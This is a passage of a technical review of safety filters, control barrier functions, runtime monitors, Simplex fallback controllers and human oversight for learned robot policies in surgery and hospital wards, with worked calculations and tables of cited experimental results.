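minimise ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to ∇h · a ≥ −γ × h

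The gradient, ∇h, points in the direction in which h grows fastest, here directly away from the zone. The filter's calculation is a quadratic programme, which means it minimises a squared quantity under linear limits. Computers solve small quadratic programmes in milliseconds. Suppose the tool is 2 millimetres from a flat boundary and the policy proposes moving at 20 millimetres per second towards it and 15 millimetres per second along it. With a gain of 5, the filter reduces the approach speed to 5 × 2 = 10 millimetres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

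With a single limit, the filter can use a formula instead of an optimisation program. The formula in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds just enough movement away from the obstacle to satisfy the limit. The paper also analyses the effect of a robot holding each command until its next cycle, which the continuous theory leaves out. When the tool is 4 millimetres from the zone, a gain of 5 permits 20 millimetres per second. Holding that command for 100 milliseconds moves the tool 2 millimetres, which is safe. A gain of 25 would permit 100 millimetres per second, and the tool would travel 10 millimetres in the same time, ending 6 millimetres inside the zone.

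The gain multiplied by the cycle time must therefore not exceed 1. Curved boundaries introduce a further error, which shrinks as the cycles get shorter. According to Yang and colleagues, steps of 10 milliseconds or less are typically short enough in simulation, but the Nagoya robot's cycle takes 100 milliseconds.

A filter can also cause a controller that worked well without it to fail. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that the combination may circle endlessly, drift away without limit or settle in the wrong place. On a ward, a robot could settle in the wrong place if a patient stands directly between it and its goal. The policy may keep commanding the robot to drive straight ahead, and once the filter removes the forward movement, no sideways movement is left to take the robot around the patient. Chen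 and colleagues adjust the controller and the filter together, which removed such resting points in numerical experiments on obstacle avoidance. Their method is for linear systems, which are much simpler than a robot controlled by a neural network.

### The Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy

Hu and colleagues applied barriers to surgery in a system they call the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy. To calculate how fast h will change, a filter needs to predict how the instrument will respond to a command. The researchers train a network to predict this from demonstrations, in the form:

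rate of change of state = f(state) + g(state) × command + error

The state is the instrument's position and orientation. The model is a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network supplies the terms f and g of an equation for continuous movement. The command appears only as a multiplier, which keeps the limit linear and the quadratic programme easy to solve. For each task, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each in SurRoL, an open-source simulator compatible with the da Vinci Research Kit.

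They measure the model's error in two ways. The first is the largest difference between the predicted and actual rates of change. The filter subtracts an allowance for this error, such as the 2 millimetres per second in the example above, from the permitted approach speed. The second is the largest error in predicting the next state, and the filter applies the limit at the worst state within that error. If the position in the example could also be wrong by 0.1 millimetres, the filter would treat a tool 1 millimetre away as 0.9 millimetres away and let it approach at up to 5 × 0.9 − 2 = 2.5 millimetres per second.

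The filter enforces two barriers at once. The spatial barrier keeps the tip of the instrument out of a no-go zone. For a spherical zone with centre c and radius r, the barrier is the tip's squared distance from c minus r². For a cylindrical zone, the tip is safe if it is outside the curved wall or beyond either end. The behavioural barrier keeps the instrument within a set distance of the nearest state in the demonstrations, because the learned model may be unreliable elsewhere.

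Hu and colleagues combined the filter with three kinds of policy:

- A reinforcement learning policy called DEX, which gets extra reward for acting like the demonstrators.
- A diffusion policy that imitates the demonstrations.
- A path follower that uses a control Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from the target that the controller has to keep reducing. It contains no learned policy, although it uses the learned model of movement.

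In simulation, the instrument had to reach a needle, retrieve gauze, pick up a needle or move a block from one peg to another, with either a cylinder or a sphere in the way. The researchers ran each combination 60 times. The table gives percentages without the filter, then with it. A safe success means the robot finished the task without entering the zone.

| Zone and task | DEX: collisions | DEX: safe successes | Diffusion: collisions | Diffusion: safe successes | Path follower: collisions | Path follower: safe successes |
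|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, reach needle | 50 → 0 | 50 → 100 | 58 → 12 | 42 → 50 | 92 → 17 | 8 → 27 |
| Cylinder, retrieve gauze | 72 → 0 | 12 → 68 | 75 → 18 | 13 → 20 | 98 → 0 | 2 → 98 |
| Cylinder, pick up needle | 98 → 0 | 0 → 87 | 100 → 5 | 0 → 12 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 88 |
| Cylinder, move block | 57 → 0 | 32 → 65 | 100 → 10 | 0 → 65 | 68 → 8 | 12 → 20 |
| Sphere, reach needle | 70 → 0 | 30 → 100 | 82 → 7 | 18 → 45 | 92 → 0 | 8 → 100 |
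| Sphere, retrieve gauze | 50 → 0 | 40 → 82 | 83 → 2 | 7 → 28 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 100 |
| Sphere, pick up needle | 98 → 0 | 0 → 62 | 97 → 2 | 3 → 12 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 87 |
| Sphere, move block | 58 → 0 | 27 → 55 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 97 | 47 → 0 | 17 → 22 |

The filter worked best with DEX, which had no collisions in 480 filtered runs. With the filter, DEX safely completed an average of 77% of its tasks, up from 24% without it. If collisions are ignored, DEX completed 85% of its tasks without the filter, so filtering lowered its completion rate by only about 8 percentage points.

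The diffusion policy did much worse. It still collided in seven of the eight settings and, on average, completed only 41% of its tasks safely, compared with 93% when collisions didn't count. When it had to pick up a needle with a cylinder in the way, it succeeded in 12% of filtered runs, collided in 5%, and neither collided nor finished in the other 83%. Hu and colleagues don't explain these unfinished runs, but a policy that keeps generating a path through the zone could stall in front of it. This is better than a collision, although a robot that often stops partway through an operation creates other risks.

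The filter added only about 1 to 4 milliseconds to the reported average computing time, so speed should not be an obstacle.

Hu and colleagues also varied the gain on a straight path with a sphere in the way. The average safety margin was 99 millimetres at a gain of 5 and 48 millimetres at a gain of 25. This fits the simple rule, which lets the tool move faster at the same distance when the gain is higher. They warn that a high gain leaves too little room to correct for delay or model errors, while a very low one can prevent the robot from doing its task. Even 48 millimetres would be a large margin inside a patient, where an instrument often has to work within millimetres of a vessel.

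DEX was tested with and without the filter over ten trials on the da Vinci Research Kit, with a spherical or cylindrical forbidden zone between the instrument and the needle or gauze it had to pick up. The instrument entered the zone in every trial without the filter and in none with it. This result is useful because the policy and the learned model were transferred from the simulator unchanged. But with no violations in ten trials, the true violation rate with the filter could still be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

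In another hardware test, the robot cut along a planned path in an artificial lung with a tumour. Without the filter, it cut through a spherical zone that represented blood vessels. With the filter, it went around the zone and returned to the path. The detour protected the vessels, but such a detour might also leave part of a tumour behind. The filter does not account for why the surgeon chose the path, so someone would have to decide whether the new cut is acceptable.

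### What the guarantee depends on

The word "guaranteed" in the system's name refers to a theorem that an instrument starting outside the zone will stay outside if the model's errors stay within their bounds. The theorem assumes these bounds hold, but Hu and colleagues estimate them from the largest errors in observed runs, and a later run can have a larger one. Even if conditions stayed exactly the same, run 101 would have about a 1 in 101 chance of producing a larger error than any in the first 100.

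The filter also changes conditions by pushing the instrument away from the paths in the demonstrations. With the diffusion policy, the error in the predicted rate of change was higher with the filter on in all eight settings. It was more than six times as high for gauze and a cylinder, the setting with 18% collisions. The error rose even more when the robot moved a block past a sphere, but there were no collisions in that setting, so the error can't be the only cause of the collisions. Still, error bounds measured without the filter would be too small.

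The behavioural barrier is supposed to prevent this by keeping the instrument near the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues set the permitted distance at 0.5 without giving a unit. If the unit is metres, as it is for the lengths of their test paths, the instrument could move half a metre from the nearest demonstration, which is too far for the barrier to restrict it much in surgery.

The zones are also fixed shapes, whereas tissue moves with breathing and when an instrument pulls on it. In the earlier example, the tool could approach at 3 millimetres per second from a distance of 1 millimetre. If the vessel could also move towards the tool at 3 millimetres per second, the tool's permitted speed at that distance would fall to zero, so it would have to stop at 1 millimetre instead of 0.4 millimetres. A filter that treats the vessel as fixed would still permit the approach. The spatial barrier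 also covers only the tip, so the instrument's shaft could enter the zone without breaking the limit.

Hu and colleagues claim a "near-zero" violation rate, which is more accurate than the system's name. Across all three policies, about 3% of filtered simulation runs ended in a collision.

They plan to use camera images to find the zones automatically. This would make the filter more practical, but the filter would then depend on recognising the zones correctly. A filter on a ward also depends on recognition. In the earlier example of a patient under a blanket, who is 1.2 metres away but appears to be 2 metres away, a filter with a gain of 0.5 per second would let the robot approach at 1 metre per second instead of 0.6.

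Some researchers state the guarantee as a probability instead. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the barrier and the model of movement, and require the expected value of h after each step to be at least a set fraction of its present value. If that fraction is 1, a bound they take from earlier work limits the probability of leaving the safe region within K steps to:

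(ξ² / (λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) × e^λ, where λ = h₀ / δ and ξ² = K × σ² / δ²

Here, h₀ is the starting value of h, σ limits the standard deviation of its random change in one step, and δ is the furthest it can fall below its expected value. If h₀ is 1, σ is 0.05 and δ is 0.2, the bound is about 1.2% for 25 steps but about 20% for 100 steps. The true probability may be much lower, but a surgeon would need to know how long such a guarantee lasts.

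A filter can also run without ever correcting a command. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of a filter with a learned model in six simulated tasks. In the four pole-balancing and small-drone tasks, h stayed positive for nearly all of the training. In the other two, a walking robot and a running robot had to stay below a speed limit, and the smallest value of h remained far below zero throughout. According to the paper, the margin for model error was large and any command satisfied the filter's limits, so the filter never intervened. Engineers should therefore check both that the software is running and that the filter changes commands they know to be unsafe.

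### When no permitted action exists

A filter can choose the nearest permitted action only if one exists. A shield ensures in advance that one will exist, as long as the surroundings behave as modelled. A control barrier function ensures this only if its designers have accounted for the limits of the motors and brakes.

The ward robot in the earlier braking example, which slows by 1 metre per second every second, needs 50 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second. If it is 40 centimetres from a patient who is standing still, the distance is still positive, but no command can prevent a collision. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, call such states inevitably unsafe. A usable barrier has to exclude them, for example by subtracting the stopping distance:

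h = distance − speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 40 centimetres and 1 metre per second, this gives −0.1 metres, so the state counts as unsafe. The filter would have started braking earlier, so that the speed at that distance was no more than about 0.89 metres per second.

Ma and colleagues tested several such measures in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles. A measure based on distance alone gave the worst safety results. One that combined distance and speed using hand-chosen weights still failed in some environments. When the researchers learned the weights together with the policy, the trained robot broke no safety limits in any environment. These tests were all in simulation, and a new ward or a worn brake could change which states are unsafe.

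Two limits can also contradict each other. Suppose a surgical tool is in the middle of a gap 0.6 millimetres wide between two vessels, with the gain of 5 and the speed error of 2 millimetres per second from the earlier example. The tool is 0.3 millimetres from each vessel, so each limit requires it to move away from that vessel at 0.5 millimetres per second or faster. It cannot move away from both at once, and holding still breaks both limits. With these settings, no command satisfies both limits anywhere in a gap narrower than 0.8 millimetres.

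The quadratic programme then has no solution, and the software needs a rule for what to do. Engineers often add slack, a heavily penalised variable that lets the filter break a limit by as little as possible. This keeps the robot moving, but the limit is no longer absolute. In the drone tests of the Koopman study, h dipped when sharp manoeuvres used the slack, then recovered. A brief dip may be acceptable for a drone's altitude, but not for an instrument beside an artery. Designers could also rank the limits, so that the robot gives up the behavioural barrier before the spatial one, or have the robot switch to a fallback controller. Hu and colleagues don't specify what their robot does when its two barriers conflict, and a hospital would need to know this before using it.

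### Filtering during training

The surgical policies were trained without no-go zones, and the filter corrected their movements only in testing, when the zones were added. This is practical because every patient's anatomy is different and a surgeon can't retrain the policy before each operation. But the diffusion policy left many tasks unfinished, which suggests that a policy may perform poorly if it was trained without such corrections.

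Yang and colleagues instead studied filtering actions during training. Their simulated robot had to cross a flat area with obstacles. Some versions trained with a filter, some with a penalty for proposing actions that the filter would change, some with both, and some with neither. The researchers then measured how often each version reached its goal in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
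|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the robot that had trained with only a filter did worse than one that had never had a filter. This fits the earlier suggestion that Mohamed and colleagues' ward robot learned less caution because a filter corrected its mistakes.

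The penalty largely solved this problem. Yang and colleagues ran a humanoid robot without a filter, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. They prefer to leave the filter out because noisy measurements and limited computing power make it difficult to run on a humanoid. The results in the same table are a good reason to keep the filter on a hospital robot, since switching it off raised the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

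*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) also tested a filter added only after training. The robot had to reach a goal in a small arena with one obstacle, and received a penalty for every step it spent in the obstacle. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it did not learn to reach the goal. Adding the filter afterwards usually turned it away from the obstacle, but it still never reached the goal. A filter that blocks bad movements can't supply a skill that the policy lacks. This result is weak evidence against filtering at deployment in general, since DEX, which had learned its tasks well, did much better in the surgical tests.

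When Guerrier and colleagues used the filter throughout training, the robot learned to reach the goal, but drove through the obstacle once they removed the filter. This happened both in simulation and with a real four-wheeled robot. A penalty without a filter failed completely, in contrast to the 91.9% that Yang and colleagues report. The rewards probably explain much of the difference, because Yang and colleagues also rewarded each step towards the goal, while Guerrier and colleagues rewarded only reaching it.

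Their most successful method began with the filter in control near the obstacle and gradually gave the policy more influence. The robot first learned to reach the goal and then to avoid the obstacle, and by the end of training it rarely came close enough to activate the filter. This training should be done in a simulator because the policy has to make some mistakes as the filter's influence decreases.

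Alshiekh and colleagues had already warned that penalising a policy for proposing forbidden actions does not ensure that the final policy will stop proposing them, and concluded that the shield has to stay on after training. It would be sensible to train a hospital robot with both a filter and a penalty, and to keep the filter on in use. Developers should also test the policy in simulation with the filter off. If it collides in most runs, as the policy trained with only a filter probably did, nearly all of the robot's safety depends on the filter's model and sensors.

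## Monitoring, fallback control and recovery

A safety filter corrects individual commands but leaves the learned policy in control. That isn't enough if the policy keeps generating dangerous commands, if its computer freezes, or if the filter has no permitted command left. For these cases, the robot needs a runtime monitor, which detects that something is wrong, and a fallback controller, a simpler program that takes over.

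### One fault from start to finish

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a small wheeled rover. A network trained by deep reinforcement learning in simulation drove it along a 20-metre corridor course in their laboratory. During one run, they threw a cardboard box in front of it:

1. Every 100 milliseconds, a lidar scanned the surroundings, and a program reduced the scan to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to each side.
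2. The monitor compared these distances with three nested zones. The outer zone limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second and the middle one to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone triggers a stop.
3. The box was in the inner zone, so the fallback controller took over from the network and stopped the rover. The monitor triggered this within one 100-millisecond cycle.
4. After such a stop, the network can drive again only when a human operator has acknowledged it.

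The 100 milliseconds do not include braking. The researchers found the zone limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. A freshly mopped hospital corridor might need larger zones. The researchers then drove the rover towards a wall or obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second to check that it stopped in time. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide.

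In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The fallback controller reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The monitor and fallback controller run in a separate software environment without internet access, so an attacker who compromises the network's environment cannot easily reach them. They can also take over if the network's output arrives too late. The tests demonstrate how the system works, but Nesti and colleagues report no failure rates from which to judge its reliability.

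### The last safe moment to switch

The rover uses the Simplex arrangement, in which a monitor switches between a capable but untrusted controller and a simple, trusted one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the trusted controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. For example, a delivery robot's trusted controller can leave the medicine undelivered.

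A learned policy is often a poor choice for recovery. Sreenivas and Rao point out in *Safe Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Robot Using Self Stabilization* that a disturbance can push a robot into a state from which it never learned to reach its goal. A fallback controller also recovers reliably only from certain states, called its region of attraction, so the monitor has to switch to it while the robot is still in that region.

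Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*) calculated this region for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Their fallback steers towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path, at up to 0.5 metres per second. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, almost 1.2 million runs in total, and kept a region from which the robot always settled back onto the path. Within this region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The robot can move 5 centimetres in one control cycle, so the monitor switches to the fallback one cycle early, at 0.631 metres. A bad angle to the path can also trigger the switch.

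The monitor then waits 12.45 seconds, the longest time the fallback needed to settle in the simulations, before it returns control to the network. Without this wait, the network and the fallback could alternate so quickly that the robot becomes unstable, even if each controller is stable alone.

The researchers tested a fully trained network and one whose training they had deliberately cut short. They ran each controller 30 times on each track in simulation. The table shows the results on a track with square corners.

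| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Regulated pure pursuit (hand-written) | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

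With the fallback, both networks stayed within 1 metre of the path. However, the undertrained one strayed up to 0.936 metres, well over the predicted 0.681, because the sharp corners created situations that the earlier simulations did not cover. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit only because the prediction had left some margin.

The trained network with its fallback was no faster than the fallback alone, and it strayed further from the path. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers about 6 metres during the 12.45-second wait, and the straight sections were 7.5 to 10 metres long, so the fallback was probably in control for much of the course. Regulated pure pursuit, an existing hand-written method, was almost twice as fast and also stayed within the limit. On a gently curved track, the network with its fallback was about 9% faster than the fallback alone. A hospital should ask for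 this comparison before it accepts the extra risk of a learned controller.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that switches between several fallback controllers as conditions change, so the learned controller can operate in more situations. The researchers report that the robot remained safe when they injected faults. These recent tests of Simplex used a rover and delivery robots, so they are only indirect evidence about robots that touch patients.

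### What a monitor can watch in surgery

The zones around the rover are an explicit rule. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes such rules from heuristic checks, which would include a detector trained to recognize normal movement. Both kinds of monitor work on robots too complex to prove safe in advance, but they give a weaker guarantee than a proof because they look for errors only while the robot is working.

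In 2024, Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues, in *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, proposed explicit rules for operations to remove a diseased oesophagus. The surgeon controls the robot throughout, and the monitor would only give warnings. With medical experts, they listed what it should watch for:

- an instrument too close to the aorta, the windpipe or another critical structure
- movements that are too fast, too slow or hesitant, or a pause of more than a few seconds
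- instruments outside the camera's view, or work at the edge of it
- instruments that touch, since the surgeon cannot feel them pressing against each other
- stitches in the wrong direction
- a phase of the operation that the surgeon has not completed.

They write these rules in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a version of temporal logic for recordings that come to an end. It has operators for "in the next state", "in every state" and "until". The rule for the aorta is:

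□(distance > d)

The box means "in every state". It is difficult to choose d, the distance from the aorta at which the monitor gives a warning. If d is zero, the warning comes when the tool has already touched the aorta, but if d is 1 centimetre, the monitor gives warnings during safe and necessary work. Gogoladze and colleagues suggest varying d with the phase of the operation and the tool's speed and direction.

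Some of the example rules would need more work before a surgeon could use them. One rule defines a hesitant movement as speed that is above a limit in one state, below it in the next and above it again in the third. If the robot records 100 states per second, these three states span only 20 milliseconds, so the rule would probably pick up more sensor noise than hesitation. The rule for stitching requires the tool to move forward along the wound in every state until the surgeon ties the knot, but surgeons also pause and move back.

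They built much less than they proposed. They recorded two stitches on the da Vinci Research Kit and converted the movement data into the states used by the rules. They reported no detection or false-alarm rates. They left out rules about anatomy because they had no reliable way to recognise it in real time.

A year later, Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues tested one rule during a real stomach-cancer operation in Utrecht (*Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*). For 15 minutes, a neural network identified four types of instrument in the da Vinci system's video, and a monitor checked that all four were in view. The surgeon received no warnings. The system processed each frame in at most 36 milliseconds, so it kept up with the video, which supplied a new frame every 40 milliseconds.

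It was less accurate. An expert checked 30 frames for each of the four instruments. The network missed 11 of the 59 cases in which an instrument was out of view (19%), and wrongly reported three of the 61 visible instruments as missing (5%). The rule was also too strict. The forceps were out of view in 19 of their 30 frames, so at least 19 frames broke it. A useful rule would apply only to instruments inside the patient at the time.

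The researchers also asked 32 surgeons which warnings they would find relevant. Only 34% chose an instrument moving outside the camera's view, the option closest to the rule tested. The most popular choice, at 81%, was excessive force on tissue. The monitor could not measure force because the da Vinci's manufacturer does not give researchers access to the robot's sensors.

A similar check is already on the market. According to HospiMedica's *AI Surgical Platform Enables Real-Time Intraoperative Decision Support*, the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared a function for Medtronic's Hugo surgical robot that notifies the surgeon when certain instruments leave the field of view. The function has no fallback controller, so the surgeon has to respond.

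### Patient or equipment?

A monitor on a ward must also distinguish alarms about the patient from alarms about the equipment. In *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026) propose taking the safety rules from care pathways, the schedules of medicines, measurements and targets that clinicians already use. Software would translate a pathway into temporal logic, and the robot could check the rules but not change them.

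In one example, a patient's upper blood pressure should be between 110 and 140. A reading of 152 scores −12 because it is 12 above the limit. The monitor reports this severity separately from its confidence, so staff can distinguish a serious problem from a doubtful measurement. Later, a measurement ends after only nine seconds, just as the blood-pressure device becomes inactive. The monitor classifies this as an equipment fault, so staff would check the device before treating the patient.

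Franchini and colleagues have not tested their system on patients, but they illustrate it with an invented day. In the evening, someone opens the pill dispenser again two minutes after the scheduled dose. The monitor flags possible tampering, locks the dispenser and alerts the clinician. Franchini and colleagues attribute the alarm partly to the patient's blood pressure not having fallen, but their pathway allows one to three hours for it to fall. After two minutes, only the number of doses could have triggered the alarm.

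### Comparing expected and observed tissue

Surgeons often pull a layer of tissue aside to expose something underneath, such as a tumour. The layer is attached to its surroundings at points that may be hard to identify before the operation, and pulling close to one can tear the tissue. *Deliberation in autonomous robotic surgery*, by Tagliabue, Meli and colleagues, describes DEFRAS, a system that performs this task while a physical simulation of the same tissue runs alongside.

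A depth camera records the surface of the real tissue. The monitor then calculates the median distance between this surface and the simulated one, and subtracts the distance it measured before the robot grasped anything. Its response depends on the result:

| Mismatch | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 mm | Continue |
| 2 to 4 mm | Halve the speed and update the model |
| 4 to 6 mm | Stop, update the model and make a new plan |
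| Over 6 mm | Stop and hand over to a person |

To update the model, a neural network estimates new attachment points from the observed shape of the tissue. The simulation also estimates the force on the tissue, because the robot has no force sensor. If the estimate exceeds 0.3 newtons, the robot slows down, or stops and makes a new plan.

The monitor might miss a small tear because it uses a median. Almost half of the surface could be far from its predicted position without changing the median much.

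Tagliabue and colleagues first tested DEFRAS in 16 simulated cases in which the robot's model had too many or too few attachment points. They counted a case as a success if the robot exposed at least 80% of the target. DEFRAS succeeded in 13 cases, and FRAS, an earlier system, succeeded in 11. In *Autonomous tissue retraction with a biomechanically informed logic based framework*, Meli, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021) had developed FRAS in simulation. FRAS also stops and makes a new plan when the force is too high, but it has no preoperative plan and does not correct its model.

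The updates brought the mismatch below 2 millimetres in 32 of 34 attempts. In one failed case, all six updates succeeded but the robot exposed only 9% of the target, which suggests that a model that matches the tissue does not guarantee that the robot can find a good plan.

The median peak force was lower with DEFRAS (0.6 newtons) than with FRAS (0.9), but DEFRAS reached 3.3 newtons in the worst case, 11 times its limit, while FRAS never exceeded 1.2. Over all 16 cases, DEFRAS exceeded the limit 653 times and FRAS 328 times. Tagliabue and colleagues warn that the FRAS estimates may be unreliable where its uncorrected model is far from reality, so the comparison is uncertain. Still, by its own estimates, DEFRAS exceeded its limit in 14 of the 16 cases.

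On the da Vinci Research Kit, DEFRAS pulled back a sheet of silicone in nine runs and exposed 94% of the target on average. Eight runs met the 80% goal, and the ninth reached 71%, although its model had started with the correct attachment points. The estimated force exceeded the limit in eight runs, by up to four times. The depth camera stood opposite the endoscope, where a patient's body would leave little room for it. Tagliabue and colleagues don't report how often the mismatch exceeded 6 millimetres, so the tests provide little evidence about the handover to a person.

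### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop is useful only if it brings the robot to a safe state, a condition it can hold without causing further harm. Nesti and colleagues also tested their system on a pendulum that a motor balances upright. If the motor stops, the pendulum falls, so the fallback controller has to keep balancing it, sending a new command every 4 milliseconds.

Clinical robots also differ in whether they can safely stand still:

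| Situation | Danger of a sudden stop | Suitable fallback | When to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot in a corridor | It may block a fire door or an emergency team | Brake, then move slowly to the side if the way is clear | After a member of staff has checked the path |
| Robot halfway through lifting a patient | The patient may drop, or hang in a painful position | Hold the load with brakes, call a nurse, and lower the patient slowly onto a bed or chair | After a nurse has examined the patient and the equipment |
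| Robot with a needle in tissue | Breathing may pull the tissue against the needle | Stop pushing, hold the needle gently, and alert the surgeon | After the surgeon has decided whether to continue or withdraw it |

Cutting power to the lifting robot could be the worst response unless its brakes engage without power. If the patient is 40 centimetres above the bed and the robot lowers them at 5 centimetres per second, they reach it in eight seconds. Gravity supplies the energy, so designers could add a mechanism that lowers the patient even when the battery is flat. Before lowering the patient, the robot must confirm that the bed or wheelchair is still underneath. If the bed or wheelchair has rolled away, the robot should hold the patient and wait for help.

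Gogoladze and colleagues note that soft tissue moves with every breath and heartbeat, so holding a needle stiffly in it can be risky. If a breath moves the tissue by 5 millimetres, a robot that resists with 1 newton per millimetre exerts a force of 5 newtons, while one that resists with 0.1 newtons per millimetre exerts only 0.5. Automatic withdrawal would also be risky, because the needle may be plugging a hole in a blood vessel. Letting go could leave the needle loose inside the patient.

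A robot that performs several tasks needs several fallbacks and a reliable way to choose between them. A sensor that measures the weight on the robot's arms would detect whether it is carrying someone more reliably than a camera would. Pressing the red emergency button should make the robot choose a fallback in the same way, since a frightened visitor won't know which kind of stop is safe.

### Why two monitors can miss the same danger

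Engineers often add a second monitor in case the first one fails. If each misses 1 danger in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same danger only once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a power cut that affects both. The probability that both miss is then:

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

The first term is the tenth of the misses that the two monitors share, and the second is the chance that both miss for separate reasons. Together they miss about 1 danger in 900, which is 11 times the rate if their misses were independent. A third monitor with the same weakness would barely help, because all three would still miss 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 danger in 1,000.

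Two networks trained on the same data may share far more than a tenth of their misses, because any gap in the data, such as a lack of patients under blankets, affects both. If they share half of their misses, they fail together in 0.005 + 0.005² of cases, or about 1 in 200, so adding the second network only halves the number of missed dangers.

Developers can measure how often two networks miss the same dangers by running both on the same recordings. If each network misses 1% of dangers and their failures are independent, the second should miss about one of every 100 dangers that the first misses. If it misses 50, the networks share about half of their failures. Collecting 100 misses from the first network takes about 10,000 recorded dangers, however, and the test can't reveal a shared weakness that never appears in the recordings.

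*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different types of sensor to reduce shared failures. Different sensors are probably safer, because different algorithms can still learn the same mistakes from the same data. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network and the monitor use the same three lidar distances. If the laser passes through a glass door, neither can respond to the door. A bumper would at least detect contact. The two controllers also run on the same circuit board, so a fault in the board could disable both.

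The common cause is less obvious in DEFRAS, where the plan and the force estimate both depend on the assumed attachment points. If these are wrong, the robot may grasp the tissue in a dangerous place and also underestimate the force there. The depth camera provides separate information, but it can reveal the error only after the tissue has started to move. A force sensor on the instrument would be a more independent check.

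### Recovery after an accident

Even good monitors and fallbacks won't prevent every accident. In *Risks of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applied to Fall Prevention Assist*, Namba and Yamada describe what follows an accident with a resilience curve, which they take from earthquake engineering. The curve plots how well the system works over time, dropping after an accident and rising as the system recovers. Earthquake researchers named four properties that improve the curve: robustness, redundancy, resourcefulness and rapidity.

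The area between the curve and full function is one way to measure the total loss. Suppose one accident cuts a ward's function to 50%, and function recovers at a steady rate over four hours. The loss is ½ × 50 × 4 = 100 percentage-point hours. If another accident cuts function only to 80% but steady recovery takes ten hours, the loss is ½ × 20 × 10, which is also 100. If we compared only recovery times, the first accident would seem much less serious.

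Namba and Yamada's four indicators of recovery (patient, surroundings, staff routine and occupied beds) can differ widely after the same accident. Staff may clear the floor in ten minutes and return to normal work in two hours, while a patient with a broken hip may need months. A single average would hide these differences, and a hospital could improve that average by cleaning floors faster. The bed indicator is also flawed because a hospital can free a bed by discharging a patient too early.

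Namba and Yamada's reward for quick recovery can also favour speed over care. Suppose the robot earns 10 points minus 1 for each minute until a fallen patient is up again. Lifting the patient at once takes two minutes and earns 8 points, while waiting for a nurse to check for fractures takes six minutes and earns 4. If one fallen patient in 20 has a fracture that lifting would make worse, the penalty for making it worse would have to exceed 80 points before waiting became the better choice (8 − 80/20 = 4).

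The discount factor makes the problem worse because the Nagoya design sets it so low that anything that happens a minute later has almost no weight. The robot's training could take into account how quickly it starts to lift the patient, but not the patient's health weeks later.

It would be better to reward the robot for completing the right steps in order: stop safely, call for help, keep the area clear and wait for the nurse's examination. Speed could still be rewarded where delay is harmful, such as in calling the nurse. The robot should not be rewarded for returning to service quickly, because engineers first need to find out what caused the accident.

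## Human oversight and shared control

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to intervene. The suturing robot hands control to the surgeon, and the lifting robot holds its patient and waits for a nurse. These safeguards work only if the person has enough time and information to prevent harm.

### Forms of oversight and levels of autonomy

People can oversee a robot by approving its plan, watching it with the power to stop it, correcting it as it works, or moving the tool together with it, which is called shared control. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment, is useful for comparing these arrangements. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the report describes autonomy in terms of four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it.

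| Form of oversight | Robot's part | Person's part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Generates and executes the plan | Selects or changes the plan, then monitors | Milling bone for a joint implant |
| Supervising with the power to stop | Selects and executes each step | Monitors and takes over if necessary | Clipping a duct under a surgeon's eye |
| Correcting by speech or hand | Executes, and changes course when told | Monitors and generates some of the options | A surgeon tells the robot to move its gripper |
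| Shared control | Executes part of the movement | Executes the rest at the same time | Both push the same instrument |

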